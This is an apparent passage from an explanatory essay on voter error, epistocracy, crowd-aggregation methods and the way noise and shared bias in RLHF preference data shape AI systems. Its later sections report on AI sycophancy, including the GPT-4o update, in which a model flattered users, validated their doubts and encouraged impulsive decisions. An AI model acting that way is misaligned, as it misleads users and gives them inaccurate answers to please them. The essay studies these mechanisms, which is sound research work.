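People may have known the right answer all along but given their party's answer until someone paid them to be correct, as the expressive theory suggests. Or the payment may have made them think more carefully, as Caplan's theory predicts. Caplan argues that the distinction doesn't matter for democracy, because real voters are in the same position as unpaid respondents. He is right about election results, but the distinction matters to anyone who wants to improve them, because teaching economics to voters who already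 know the facts won't change their votes.

Both 2015 studies concern mistakes that divide the parties, and many of these would cancel across a whole electorate. Caplan's claim is about mistakes that most people share. One could test it directly by paying people for correct answers to questions such as how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, and seeing whether their average answer moved closer to the truth.

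Experiments on payment in general give Caplan less support. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for performing well. Most often, higher pay had no effect on average performance, and no replicated study had eliminated violations of rationality just by paying more. Caplan replies that experiments rarely last more than a few hours, while in ordinary life people have years to learn a skill that pays. The volunteers are usually trying hard already, and few experiments involve religion or politics, where people may want to believe the wrong answer.

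These are reasonable points, but Caplan also describes the public's economic errors as knee-jerk reactions that people easily overcome in private life. If so, a few minutes and a few dollars should correct many of them. If economics is as counterintuitive as Friedman says, people would need much longer, and their mistakes would look more like ignorance.

### Mistakes with no obvious appeal

Some shared errors don't seem to comfort anyone. Most households in the survey by Andre and colleagues believed that higher interest rates raise inflation, and it is hard to see what pleasure they get from believing this. People also held their mistaken beliefs about new housing and rents more weakly than one would expect if they cherished them.

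Intuition could also explain some mistakes about trade. Zero-sum thinking is the assumption that one side can gain only if another loses. It is correct for poker or dividing a cake, so applying it to imports is an understandable mistake. Caplan doubts that lack of information alone could cause this mistake, because people gain from trade every time they shop. But a shopper who gains from buying cheap shoes doesn't learn what happened to the people who used to make them.

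The two explanations are compatible. In a footnote to his reply on Cato Unbound, Caplan agrees that evolutionary psychology can help explain which economic mistakes people make, and sees no conflict with his claim that people make fewer mistakes when the mistakes harm them more. An intuition could explain the direction of an error, while so few people may correct it because it does them little harm.

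Lofthouse (2026) suggests that moral feelings may be behind the biases Caplan describes. People may sympathise more with fellow citizens than with distant foreigners, and may support protecting inefficient industries because they think it is unfair for anyone to lose a job. Such feelings could distort people's beliefs about trade, but someone who shares them could also understand exactly what a tariff costs and still think it worthwhile.

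Party leaders may also cause shared mistakes. Farrell, Mercier and Schwartzberg (2022) write in *Analytical Democratic Theory* that leaders influence their supporters on some issues but follow what they take to be public opinion on others. Opposing leaders often mislead their supporters in opposite directions, so party cues best explain an error shared by the whole electorate when leaders on both sides make it.

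Farrell and colleagues add that corrections rarely backfire, which fits the experiments in which facts changed people's political opinions. Social pressure may matter less in a secret ballot than in public. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer, but hardly anyone did so when they could answer privately.

If people accept good evidence, some errors may last because people rarely see that evidence or because their news is slanted. Studying more doesn't necessarily help. Friedman argues on Cato Unbound that well-informed people can absorb so much information because they fit it to a theory, and that they tend to miss facts that don't fit.

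### If mistakes cost people more

These explanations make different predictions about what would happen if people had to pay more for their own mistakes.

| Cause of the error | What happens when people's own stakes rise |
|---|---|
| Rational ignorance | They look for information, and make fewer errors as they learn |
| Rational irrationality | They think harder, and their beliefs become more accurate |
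| Expressive voting | They vote differently but believe the same things |
| Misleading intuition | Little changes unless they learn to see the question differently |
| Party cues | They check what their leaders say or find a more reliable guide |
| Slanted information | Little changes until they can find a better source |

A voter's expected loss from a false belief depends on how much harm the policy would do and on the chance that their vote decides the outcome. When that chance is almost zero, the expected loss stays close to zero even if the policy becomes more harmful, so raising the harm is a poor test of whether higher stakes reduce errors. Caplan reports that American men who could be drafted supported the draft about as much as other people did. Their lives were at stake, but they had no more influence over the policy than anyone else. A better test would give people more control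 over the result or pay them individually for being right.

How quickly people's answers improve would also help explain their errors. If answers improve as soon as someone offers payment, people probably knew the answer or could work it out with a little thought. If answers improve only after people have had time to read, ignorance is the more likely cause. If neither time nor money helps, the cause is more likely a misleading intuition or bad information. The football fans who bet in the experiment by Simmons and colleagues had both time and a financial incentive, and their bias still grew.

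## What weighting people by competence does to noise and to bias

If shared errors last partly because they do each voter so little harm, one remedy is to give more influence to people who make fewer of them. In the nineteenth century, the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the educated, and some philosophers today would restrict voting to people who pass a test of political knowledge. Both are forms of epistocracy, or rule by those who know. Weighting people by competence can reduce error, but it affects noise and bias quite differently.

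### The arithmetic of unequal weights

Suppose everyone in a group estimates the same quantity, and person i has weight wᵢ and bias bᵢ. The group's answer is the weighted average of the estimates, and its bias is

group bias = Σwᵢbᵢ / Σwᵢ

where Σ means adding up over everyone. A weighted average of people's estimates therefore carries the weighted average of their biases. Giving some people extra weight pulls the group's bias towards theirs, whatever theirs happens to be.

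Unequal weights also make a large group behave like a smaller one. If everyone is equally noisy and their errors are unrelated, the group's answer is as noisy as a plain average of this many people:

effective number of voices = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

When 1,000 people have equal weights, the effective number of people is 1,000. If one of them has a weight of 1,000 and the others a weight of 1, the effective number is about four, because half of that person's random error goes into the result. Pollsters call this number Kish's effective sample size. *Effective Sample Size and Weighting Efficiency*, a manual page for the survey software svyweight, describes it as a general measure of how much weighting increases error.

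Suppose 1,000 people estimate something whose true value is zero. The estimates of the 800 less competent people scatter by 20, and those of the 200 more competent people by 10. The table shows the size of the group's bias, in either direction, when everyone counts equally and when only the more competent people count.

| Bias of the 800 | Bias of the 200 | Everyone counts equally | Only the 200 count |
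|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 5.2 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | −4 | 0.8 | 4 |

In all three cases, noise is about 0.6 when everyone counts and 0.7 when only the 200 more competent people do. In the first case, the more competent people are also less biased, so counting only them removes most of the error. In the second, their estimates are less scattered but no closer to the truth on average, so excluding the other 800 people leaves the error almost unchanged. In the third, only the more competent people share a bias, so excluding everyone else raises the error from 0.8 to 4.

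Excluding people is a crude way to reduce noise. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) uses the standard result that noise is smallest when each person's weight is inversely proportional to the square of their noise. Here, the more competent people get four times the weight of the others. The effective number of voices falls to 640, but noise also falls, from 0.58 to 0.50 points, because the extra weight goes to people who are less noisy. In the third case, the same weights add 1.2 points of bias.

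Noise is larger relative to bias in a small group. With eight less competent and two more competent people, noise is 5.8 under equal weights and 5.0 under the four-to-one weights. Even in the third case, weighting reduces the typical error from 5.9 to 5.4, whereas with 1,000 people it raises the error from 1.0 to 2.1. A panel of ten can therefore gain from giving its more competent members more weight, even if they share a modest bias. An electorate has almost no noise to remove, so the effect of weighting depends mainly on whether the people who get more weight are less biased.

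Weighting corrects a shared bias only when the bias gets smaller as measured competence rises. (The exact change in the group's bias is the covariance between weights and biases, divided by the average weight.) The exception is when two groups err in opposite directions, because some mixture of them will then be less biased than either one alone. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) similarly conclude in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* that the best person to add to a crowd is often the one whose judgments differ most from everyone else's, even if that person is less skilled. But someone who knew the biases well enough to balance them could subtract them from the estimates instead.

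Weighting also depends on how well competence can be measured. According to *Finding the Epistocrats* (2023), a competent voter needs a grasp of the facts, moral knowledge, and the motivation to act on that moral knowledge, and an exam can identify only some of these.

In Caplan's survey, the most educated people disagreed with economists 81% as much as the average person did. If economists are right, counting just the most educated people's answers would remove only about a fifth of the public's bias.

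### What else comes with competence

In an electorate, whatever makes people competent may also give them a shared bias. David Estlund, who debated Caplan on this subject, set out the argument in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003). He accepts that a well-educated population would tend to govern itself more wisely, other things being equal. But it doesn't follow that educated people should have extra votes, because they may be more likely than others to have some trait that makes their judgment worse. For example, if people who seek an education were more racist than others, even after getting it, their racism could cancel out the benefit of what they learned.

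This is the demographic objection. Estlund argues that race, class and gender bias people's judgment even if everyone acts in good faith. He thinks this is one of the best reasons to reject the literacy tests that kept many poor black people in the American South from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

Sceptics could still object even if the extra votes went to a sample of educated people that matched the population by race, class and gender. One might point out that the sample doesn't match by religion, which the organisers could fix. Another might suspect that it still contains too many racists or sexists, which would be very hard to check. A third might suspect only that educated people share some harmful trait nobody has thought of. Estlund argues that these doubts are reasonable, though not necessarily correct, and that a government must be able to justify its voting rules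 to every reasonable person.

He admits that this reasoning also works against some arguments for equal voting. If someone says that rural voters need equal power because they understand things city people miss, a sceptic can reply that living in the country may also come with harmful traits.

Ingham and Wiens's *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* makes the objection more general and relies less on what reasonable people might doubt. It treats the problem as ordinary selection bias. Statins lower a person's risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because people take them when their risk is already high. Similarly, political knowledge could improve the vote of everyone who has it, and those people could still vote worse than everyone else.

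A single vote achieves little, so people who learn about politics probably have other reasons for doing so. Ingham and Wiens suggest that many well-informed people are partisans who enjoy finding support for what they already believe, or who want to win arguments. A test of political knowledge would then also select for partisanship.

Some invented numbers show how much damage this could do. Suppose half of voters are partisan and half are apathetic. Without political knowledge, partisans choose the better option 35% of the time and apathetic voters 60%. Knowledge adds 10 percentage points in both groups, but 80% of partisans have it and only 10% of apathetic voters do.

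| Who votes | How often the average voter is right |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 52% |
| Only informed voters | 48% |
| Everyone, after all have become informed | 57.5% |

In this example, if people vote independently, a large electorate that includes everyone will almost certainly choose the better option. A large electorate of only informed voters will almost certainly choose the worse one, even though knowledge made each of them more likely to be right. Teaching the uninformed would help, but excluding them would do harm.

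The trait that comes with competence doesn't have to be a failing. In another example from Ingham and Wiens, members of a racial minority are less likely to go to university and more likely to work in unionised jobs, where they come to favour a party with historical links to unions. If that party is the better choice in one election, people without degrees will vote better than graduates, even though neither group reasoned better than the other. At the next election, graduates could vote better.

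Ingham and Wiens conclude that we have no reason to expect informed voters to choose better than voters in general. They don't claim that informed voters choose worse, or that their argument supports universal suffrage. They also explain why the argument doesn't rule out letting engineers choose between two bridge designs. Engineers may differ from other people in class and gender, but these traits probably don't affect which design they think is stronger, and we can exclude anyone with a financial interest.

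That last point suggests a limit to their scepticism, because some questions that voters face are more like the bridge than others. Where a good benchmark exists, as with the share of the budget that goes to foreign aid, researchers can check whether people who know more are also less biased. The objection is strongest against a general licence to vote, which would apply to every question on the ballot, including those where nobody knows who is biased.

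### Brennan's reply

Jason Brennan, a leading defender of epistocracy, replies that existing democracies have the same defect. In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), he points out that people with higher incomes, members of ethnic majorities and the employed are more likely to vote, even where voting is compulsory. Someone who doesn't vote has a weight of zero, so ordinary elections already weight people unequally.

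This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that equal voting rights produce a representative electorate, but it does little to defend the best-known forms of epistocracy. Brennan ranks eight systems by how little extra power they give to advantaged people. Compulsory voting comes third, voluntary voting fourth, extra votes for the knowledgeable seventh, and restricting the vote to the knowledgeable last.

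Brennan also argues that voters mostly don't vote in their own interest, so an electorate with too many advantaged people wouldn't necessarily favour them. Ingham and Wiens answer that self-interest is only one way a person's background can affect their vote. As Caplan argues, even people who vote for the good of the country can share a mistaken idea of what is good for it.

In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, Brennan says that the case against the remaining forms of epistocracy relies on questionable empirical assumptions. So does the case for them, and much of the disagreement is about which side has the burden of proof. Epistocrats want to take votes away from people who now have them, so it seems reasonable to put that burden on epistocrats.

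Brennan's second-best system is an enfranchisement lottery, an idea from the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra. Officials would choose a random sample of citizens before each election, and only those who then took part in a programme of study could vote. If everyone in the sample took part, the lottery would inform partisans and apathetic people in equal numbers, so the invented electorate would be right 57.5% of the time.

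Brennan's version adds a test at the end, and Ingham and Wiens object that this brings back the selection bias. If 90% of the partisans passed but only half of the apathetic people did, those allowed to vote would be right 54% of the time, which is less often than if there were no test.

### Leaving the decision to others

People can also give themselves less weight by abstaining. McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, analyses an election in which everybody wants the same outcome but some people are better than others at judging how to get it. Each person's opinion has between a 50% and a 100% chance of being right, and each person knows their own chance. The less informed people prefer to abstain, even though voting is no burden.

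Suppose a group has two members, one who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 55% of the time, and they toss a coin when they disagree. The group chooses correctly 72.5% of the time if both vote, but 90% of the time if the less accurate member abstains.

In a larger group, abstaining can make sense because the other voters are usually right, so the better option is more likely to be one vote ahead than one vote behind. Another vote for it would often change nothing, but a vote for the worse option could turn a narrow win into a tie. Economists call this the swing voter's curse.

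McMurray shows that many people besides a few experts would vote in a national election. In simple examples, between 50% and 60% of citizens vote, including some with below-average expertise, because a large number of moderately good opinions is still worth having. This is also the best level of turnout in the model. Requiring everyone to vote would count the weakest opinions as much as the strongest, while letting only experts vote would lose useful information.

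Real voters sometimes behave like this. Many people who are already filling in a ballot leave some contests blank, although completing them would take almost no extra effort. In the laboratory evidence McMurray cites, participants followed this kind of logic in some experiments but not in another that was very simple.

Voluntary abstention, however, does little to correct a shared bias. McMurray assumes that nobody does worse than chance and that people's errors are unrelated once the facts are fixed, which rules out shared bias. Abstention also depends on people knowing how little they know, and the voters Caplan describes, who are certain that immigration does harm, have no reason to stay at home. It can even backfire, because if the uninformed voters in the invented electorate all abstained, they would leave the decision to people who are right only 48% of the time.

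### Counting simulated votes

Ahlstrom-Vij would let everyone take part, but would decide the election by simulating how they would all have voted if fully informed. He calls this modelled democracy. The same method raised support for remaining in the European Union from 49.4% to 54.5% in British survey data.

Brennan considers this a form of epistocracy and ranks it first. Ahlstrom-Vij denies that it is one, because nobody loses the right to take part. It answers the simplest version of the demographic objection, since poor or rural people would keep their full share of the total no matter how few of them were informed.

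Within each of those groups, though, the model in effect shifts weight from uninformed members to informed ones. Suppose 2,000 people answer a survey, and 20 of the 500 people in one group are informed, compared with 480 of the 1,500 in the other. If the informed members of each group represented the whole group, each of the 20 would have a weight of 25 and each of the 480 a weight of about 3. The survey's effective sample size would then be only about 233. A model that assumed knowledge affects both groups in similar ways would reduce the effective sample size less, and in a national election it would still be large enough. Ahlstrom-Vij's referendum model estimates 67 quantities from 1,467 people, and he would not want to use one like it in a place with fewer than 1,000 voters.

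Choosing which characteristics to include is a harder problem. When Ahlstrom-Vij left out party and union membership, simulated support for Remain rose to 55.7%. When he added a measure of authoritarianism to the original model, it fell to 51.9%. All three models shifted opinion toward Remain, by between 2.5 and 6.3 points. Had actual support been 46%, shifts of those sizes would have meant that Remain lost under one model and won under another, so parties would have good reason to fight over the choice of model.

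Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging the results of several reasonable models, which here would give about 54%. Averaging works for errors that differ from one model to the next. But models, like people, can share a bias, and if all of them leave out the same trait, their average will be wrong too.

Ingham and Wiens object to modelled votes because well-informed people may differ from others in ways that no model measures. In the invented electorate, a model that couldn't distinguish partisans from apathetic voters would predict that 48% of an informed public would choose the better option. The true figure is 57.5%, so the model would pick the wrong winner.

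### Asking people what others will say

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) describe the "surprisingly popular" method in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. This requires no test of competence and no model of informed opinion.

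One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city. To explain why the method works, Prelec and colleagues imagine that 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67% would say yes if it weren't. In this example, people know both percentages but don't know for sure whether Philadelphia is the capital.

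Those who say yes think Philadelphia is probably the capital, so they predict that about 86% of people will say yes. Those who say no are fairly sure it isn't, but they realise that many others will be fooled, so they predict about 71%. The average prediction is 81%, but only 67% say yes. This makes "yes" less popular than people expected and "no" more popular, so the method chooses "no", which is correct.

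Weighting people by their confidence would not have worked. In this example, those who say no are 83% sure and those who say yes are 67% sure, but twice as many people say yes, so yes still wins. Prelec and colleagues also construct a second question with exactly the same split of votes and the same confidence, but for which the correct answer is yes. No method that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right.

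They tried the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions for which they recorded people's confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. The improvement was largest for state capitals, at 48%, and was only 14% for general knowledge.

Some of the judges who priced the artworks were art professionals, and they shared a bias toward low prices. Most art is cheap, so a professional who doesn't recognise a work will sensibly guess a low price. Majority voting made this bias worse. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel said so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from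 50% to about 25%, which corrected much of the bias without anyone having to identify the best experts.

Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that the usual picture of a crowd as a set of noisy instruments ignores the fact that some evidence is widely known and some is concentrated in small groups. The method finds the evidence concentrated in small groups. It can't help when nobody has the evidence or when the evidence is misleading.

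The method could also select a false answer that only a minority believes. Suppose 10% of people think the moon landings were faked, but on average people predict that 5% will say so. The false answer is then surprisingly popular. The method relies on the assumption that people who disagree with the majority do so because they know something, which is a safer assumption about state capitals than about politics.

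People must also be able to predict one another's answers. The economist Aurélien Baillon told MIT that if they have no idea and guess an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority's. In an election, voters might also be tempted to lie, since a candidate's supporters could make their side look surprisingly popular by predicting that it would do badly. Prelec and colleagues would discourage this with a scoring system that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions, but in a secret ballot nobody could tell which voters had earned the reward.

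## Random error and shared bias in AI preference data

Developers of AI systems also pool many people's judgments, but the process has more steps than counting votes. Developers use people's choices to build a scoring model, then train an AI system to get high scores from it. Random errors mostly cancel, as they do in a large electorate, but shared errors remain, and training the AI system on the scores can make them several times larger.

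### How choices become training

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers then train it to respond to requests, using example answers written by people or other AI systems, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. They usually use preference data afterwards, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A rater reads a question and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The developer collects thousands of these choices and trains a reward model on them. The reward model gives every answer a score, r, and the usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

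chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where exp(x) is the number 2.718… raised to the power x. Only the gap between the two scores matters. Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, while an answer that leads by one point should win 73% of the time and one that leads by two points 88%. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible. If raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, the gap settles at about 1.39.

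The reward model then has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it relies on whatever features were more common in the answers raters preferred.

In the final step, the AI system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the system from moving too far from the way it wrote before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result, which is

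new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / λ)

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and λ is the strength of the penalty. The smaller λ is, the more the scores change the system's behaviour. Some developers get a similar effect by having the system write many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Others use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the system on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

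### What random errors do

Suppose that raters sometimes misread an answer or click the wrong button, so that a random fraction e of their choices come out the wrong way round. If p is the share of raters who really prefer A, the data will show

recorded preference = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

When p is 80% and e is 20%, the recorded preference is 68%. As long as fewer than half the labels flip, the preferred answer still wins more often than it loses, and with enough data it gets the higher score. But the gap between the scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, much as guessing pulls a poll towards 50%. The developer also needs nearly three times as many comparisons to detect a slight preference.

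An error rate of 20% is plausible. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI assistants should use what they remember about a user, had ten people repeat some of their comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. People with fixed preferences who gave the wrong answer 20% of the time would also match their earlier choices 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But the study is small, and some of the ten may have changed their minds.

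Different people can agree with one another more often than that. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled comparisons. If they all wanted the same thing and erred independently, each would have been wrong about 11% of the time. AI judges agreed with each other on more than 90%. But agreement rates can reveal only noise, not shared bias, because two judges who both favor flattering answers will also agree with each other.

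In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people were least consistent when they had only slightly preferred one answer. They chose the same side again in 17 of 29 such cases (58.6%), not much better than chance. This noise usually does little harm, because it hardly matters which of two nearly equal answers raters choose. It does more harm when one answer is much better but raters have trouble seeing why.

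### Noise on the hard questions

Suppose raters like clear answers and correct answers. They can compare clarity on any question. But on easy questions both answers are usually correct, so only their choices on hard questions show how much they value correctness, and there they often misjudge which answer is correct. The table shows what happens if 5% of clarity labels and 40% of correctness labels flip.

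| Quality | Preference without errors | Recorded preference | Score gap without errors | Score gap learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 80% | 77% | 1.39 | 1.21 |
| Correctness | 90% | 58% | 2.20 | 0.32 |

Clear answers still beat unclear ones, and correct answers still beat incorrect ones. But correctness was worth more than clarity before the errors and is now worth about a quarter as much. If the scores for the two qualities add up, error-free raters would prefer a muddled correct answer to a clear wrong one 69% of the time, but the reward model would predict that the clear wrong answer wins 71% of the time. Collecting more labels would not help, because the noise has changed the relative value of the two qualities.

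*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowd workers without internet access each chose between an answer that explained why the misconception was wrong and one that persuasively agreed with it. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably on the misconceptions that were hardest to recognise as false.

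Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that the AI company Anthropic used to train Claude 2. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the persuasive false answer above the truthful explanation 45% of the time. When the truthful answer was only a short correction with no explanation, the false answer scored higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. This was a demanding test, because the researchers generated 4,096 false answers for each misconception and kept the one another reward model scored highest. But training also searches for answers that score highly, so an AI system can end up producing the kind of answer that is hardest to judge.

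### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some ratings used in RLHF may not reflect a preference at all. They draw on Converse's 1964 finding that many people answer survey questions without a stable opinion. They looked at two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people score AI answers or the harmfulness of requests on a 100-point scale.

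Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and that 14 others reflected preferences people had made up on the spot. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent cases, not to all ratings.

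PluriHarms contained three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. When the same person rated both requests in a pair, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. One person gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language.

Inconsistency like this would largely cancel out if it raised harm scores as often as it lowered them. But in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive.

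That interpretation is less certain than the measured figures. Random answers pull an average towards the middle of the scale, so if consistent raters scored most requests well above 50, careless raters would give them lower scores on average without being any more permissive. People who give nearly everything a high score also have less room to be inconsistent. And consistent raters could be too strict, which nobody can rule out without an independent benchmark for harm.

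The rest of the paper proposes sorting ratings into four types, from no opinion to genuine preference, and suggests tests to tell them apart, such as repeating a question later or rewording it. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering ratings this way would produce better reward models.

### How training enlarges a shared liking

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one of them flatters the user. Without any bias, raters would choose each answer half the time, and random flips would leave the split at 50–50. Now suppose that in a fifth of the comparisons, something makes raters 15 points more likely to choose the flattering answer. In general, if a fraction f of choices shift by an amount δ,

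recorded preference = p + fδ

In an example from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the flattering answer wins 53% of comparisons, however many labels the developer collects. The reward model learns to score that answer 0.12 points higher, as if flattery made it slightly better.

The final step of training can turn this small lead into a large one. If the AI system was equally likely to give either answer before this step and λ is 0.1, the flattering answer becomes exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3, times as likely as the plain one. The system then gives the flattering answer 77% of the time, although raters chose it only 53% of the time. Caplan's word "compound" describes this step better than it describes averaging.

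A preference for long answers would work the same way. Raters may choose longer answers because they contain more useful information, or because they look thorough. If the reward model scores answers higher for length itself, training will make the AI system's answers longer even when there is nothing useful to add.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters' state of mind could be one cause of shared bias. People who read distressing material all day at work might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. Because many raters work for the same contractors under similar conditions, their preferences might shift in the same direction at the same time. The paper reports no data on whether this happens, and its evidence of strain among workers comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. The values of f and δ in the example are illustrative. The arithmetic applies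 to any shared bias, but the claim about raters' moods is a hypothesis. The paper includes five predictions and a plan for testing it.

Shared working conditions would also make the data less informative than they look. If 1,000 raters work in five groups of 200 and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This makes the average lean harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

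Partisan errors, which partly cancel in an election, can also leave a shared bias in preference data. Suppose conservative and liberal users each prefer answers that agree with their own side. Their political biases cancel, but Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn from both groups that agreement with the user is good.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

Many researchers have blamed preference data for sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its users. Sharma and colleagues provided much of the early evidence. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, and had an AI system compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching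 the user's views was consistently among the most influential. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

Later, *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three other preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but they were no more likely to accept how the user had framed the problem.

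These studies left open whether the agreement was a mistake, since a good answer should agree with a user who is right. To address this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, first judged whether the user's claim was valid. They applied an AI grader, which matched human judgments about 92% of the time in tests, to three datasets. HH-RLHF comes from crowd workers, and Chatbot Arena comes from members of the public comparing AI models. Community Alignment comes from raters in five countries and was designed for studying differences in values. The table shows how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

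| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters preferred agreement overall, but often when it was warranted. The third and fourth rows are more worrying, particularly for Chatbot Arena, where raters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. In Community Alignment, they slightly favoured disagreement. The preference for agreement therefore depends on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that if most users in the data happen to be right, a reward model could learn to reward agreement whether or not it is warranted.

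Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because they may share the misconception in the question. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid claims fits this idea, but the overall preference for agreement was slightly larger in HH-RLHF. The datasets also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be a good test.

Even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, the reward model may not give it a higher average score. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the user's mistake is obvious. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the large score difference in the tenth comparison slightly outweighs the nine small ones combined, so correction gets the higher average score.

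Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement in practice, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the AI system's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions.

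The researchers then had an AI system write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less common on the rest. Training on scores therefore amplifies good or bad judgment, depending on which the reward model has learned to favour. It has little effect when the system already almost never agrees with a particular mistake, because there is little of that behaviour to amplify.

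### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of an AI system becoming too agreeable is that of GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update to it on 25 April 2025. Over the next two days it became clear that the new version was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

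According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down often identifies a real problem, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that adding this signal, along with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

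OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update also looked good, although none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

Those user tests were a weak check on the ratings because both came from the same kind of people. If users tend to like flattery, their ratings will train a model to flatter them, and other users will then approve of the result. Testing the update on more users would have measured their approval more precisely without revealing the problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point about reward models, which developers often check against choices kept out of the training data. If the same raters made those choices, a reward model that has learned their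 bias will do well on the test.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and gave no figures for how much the user ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI thought each change might have played a part. The episode shows that a model can please users and still behave badly, but the effect of their ratings can't be separated from the effects of the other changes.

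### How much of the problem comes from raters?

Newer evidence suggests that AI systems learn much of their sycophancy before developers use any preference data. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They tested every copy for three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning correct answers when challenged, adopting the user's opinions, and being too accommodating when giving personal advice.

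This gave nine comparisons of models before and after preference training. In each, the model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase was in Tülu 3's tendency to adopt users' opinions, which rose from 84.8% to 92.0%. On the test of whether models abandon correct answers, preference training reduced Tülu 3's score from 50.9% to 45.1%.

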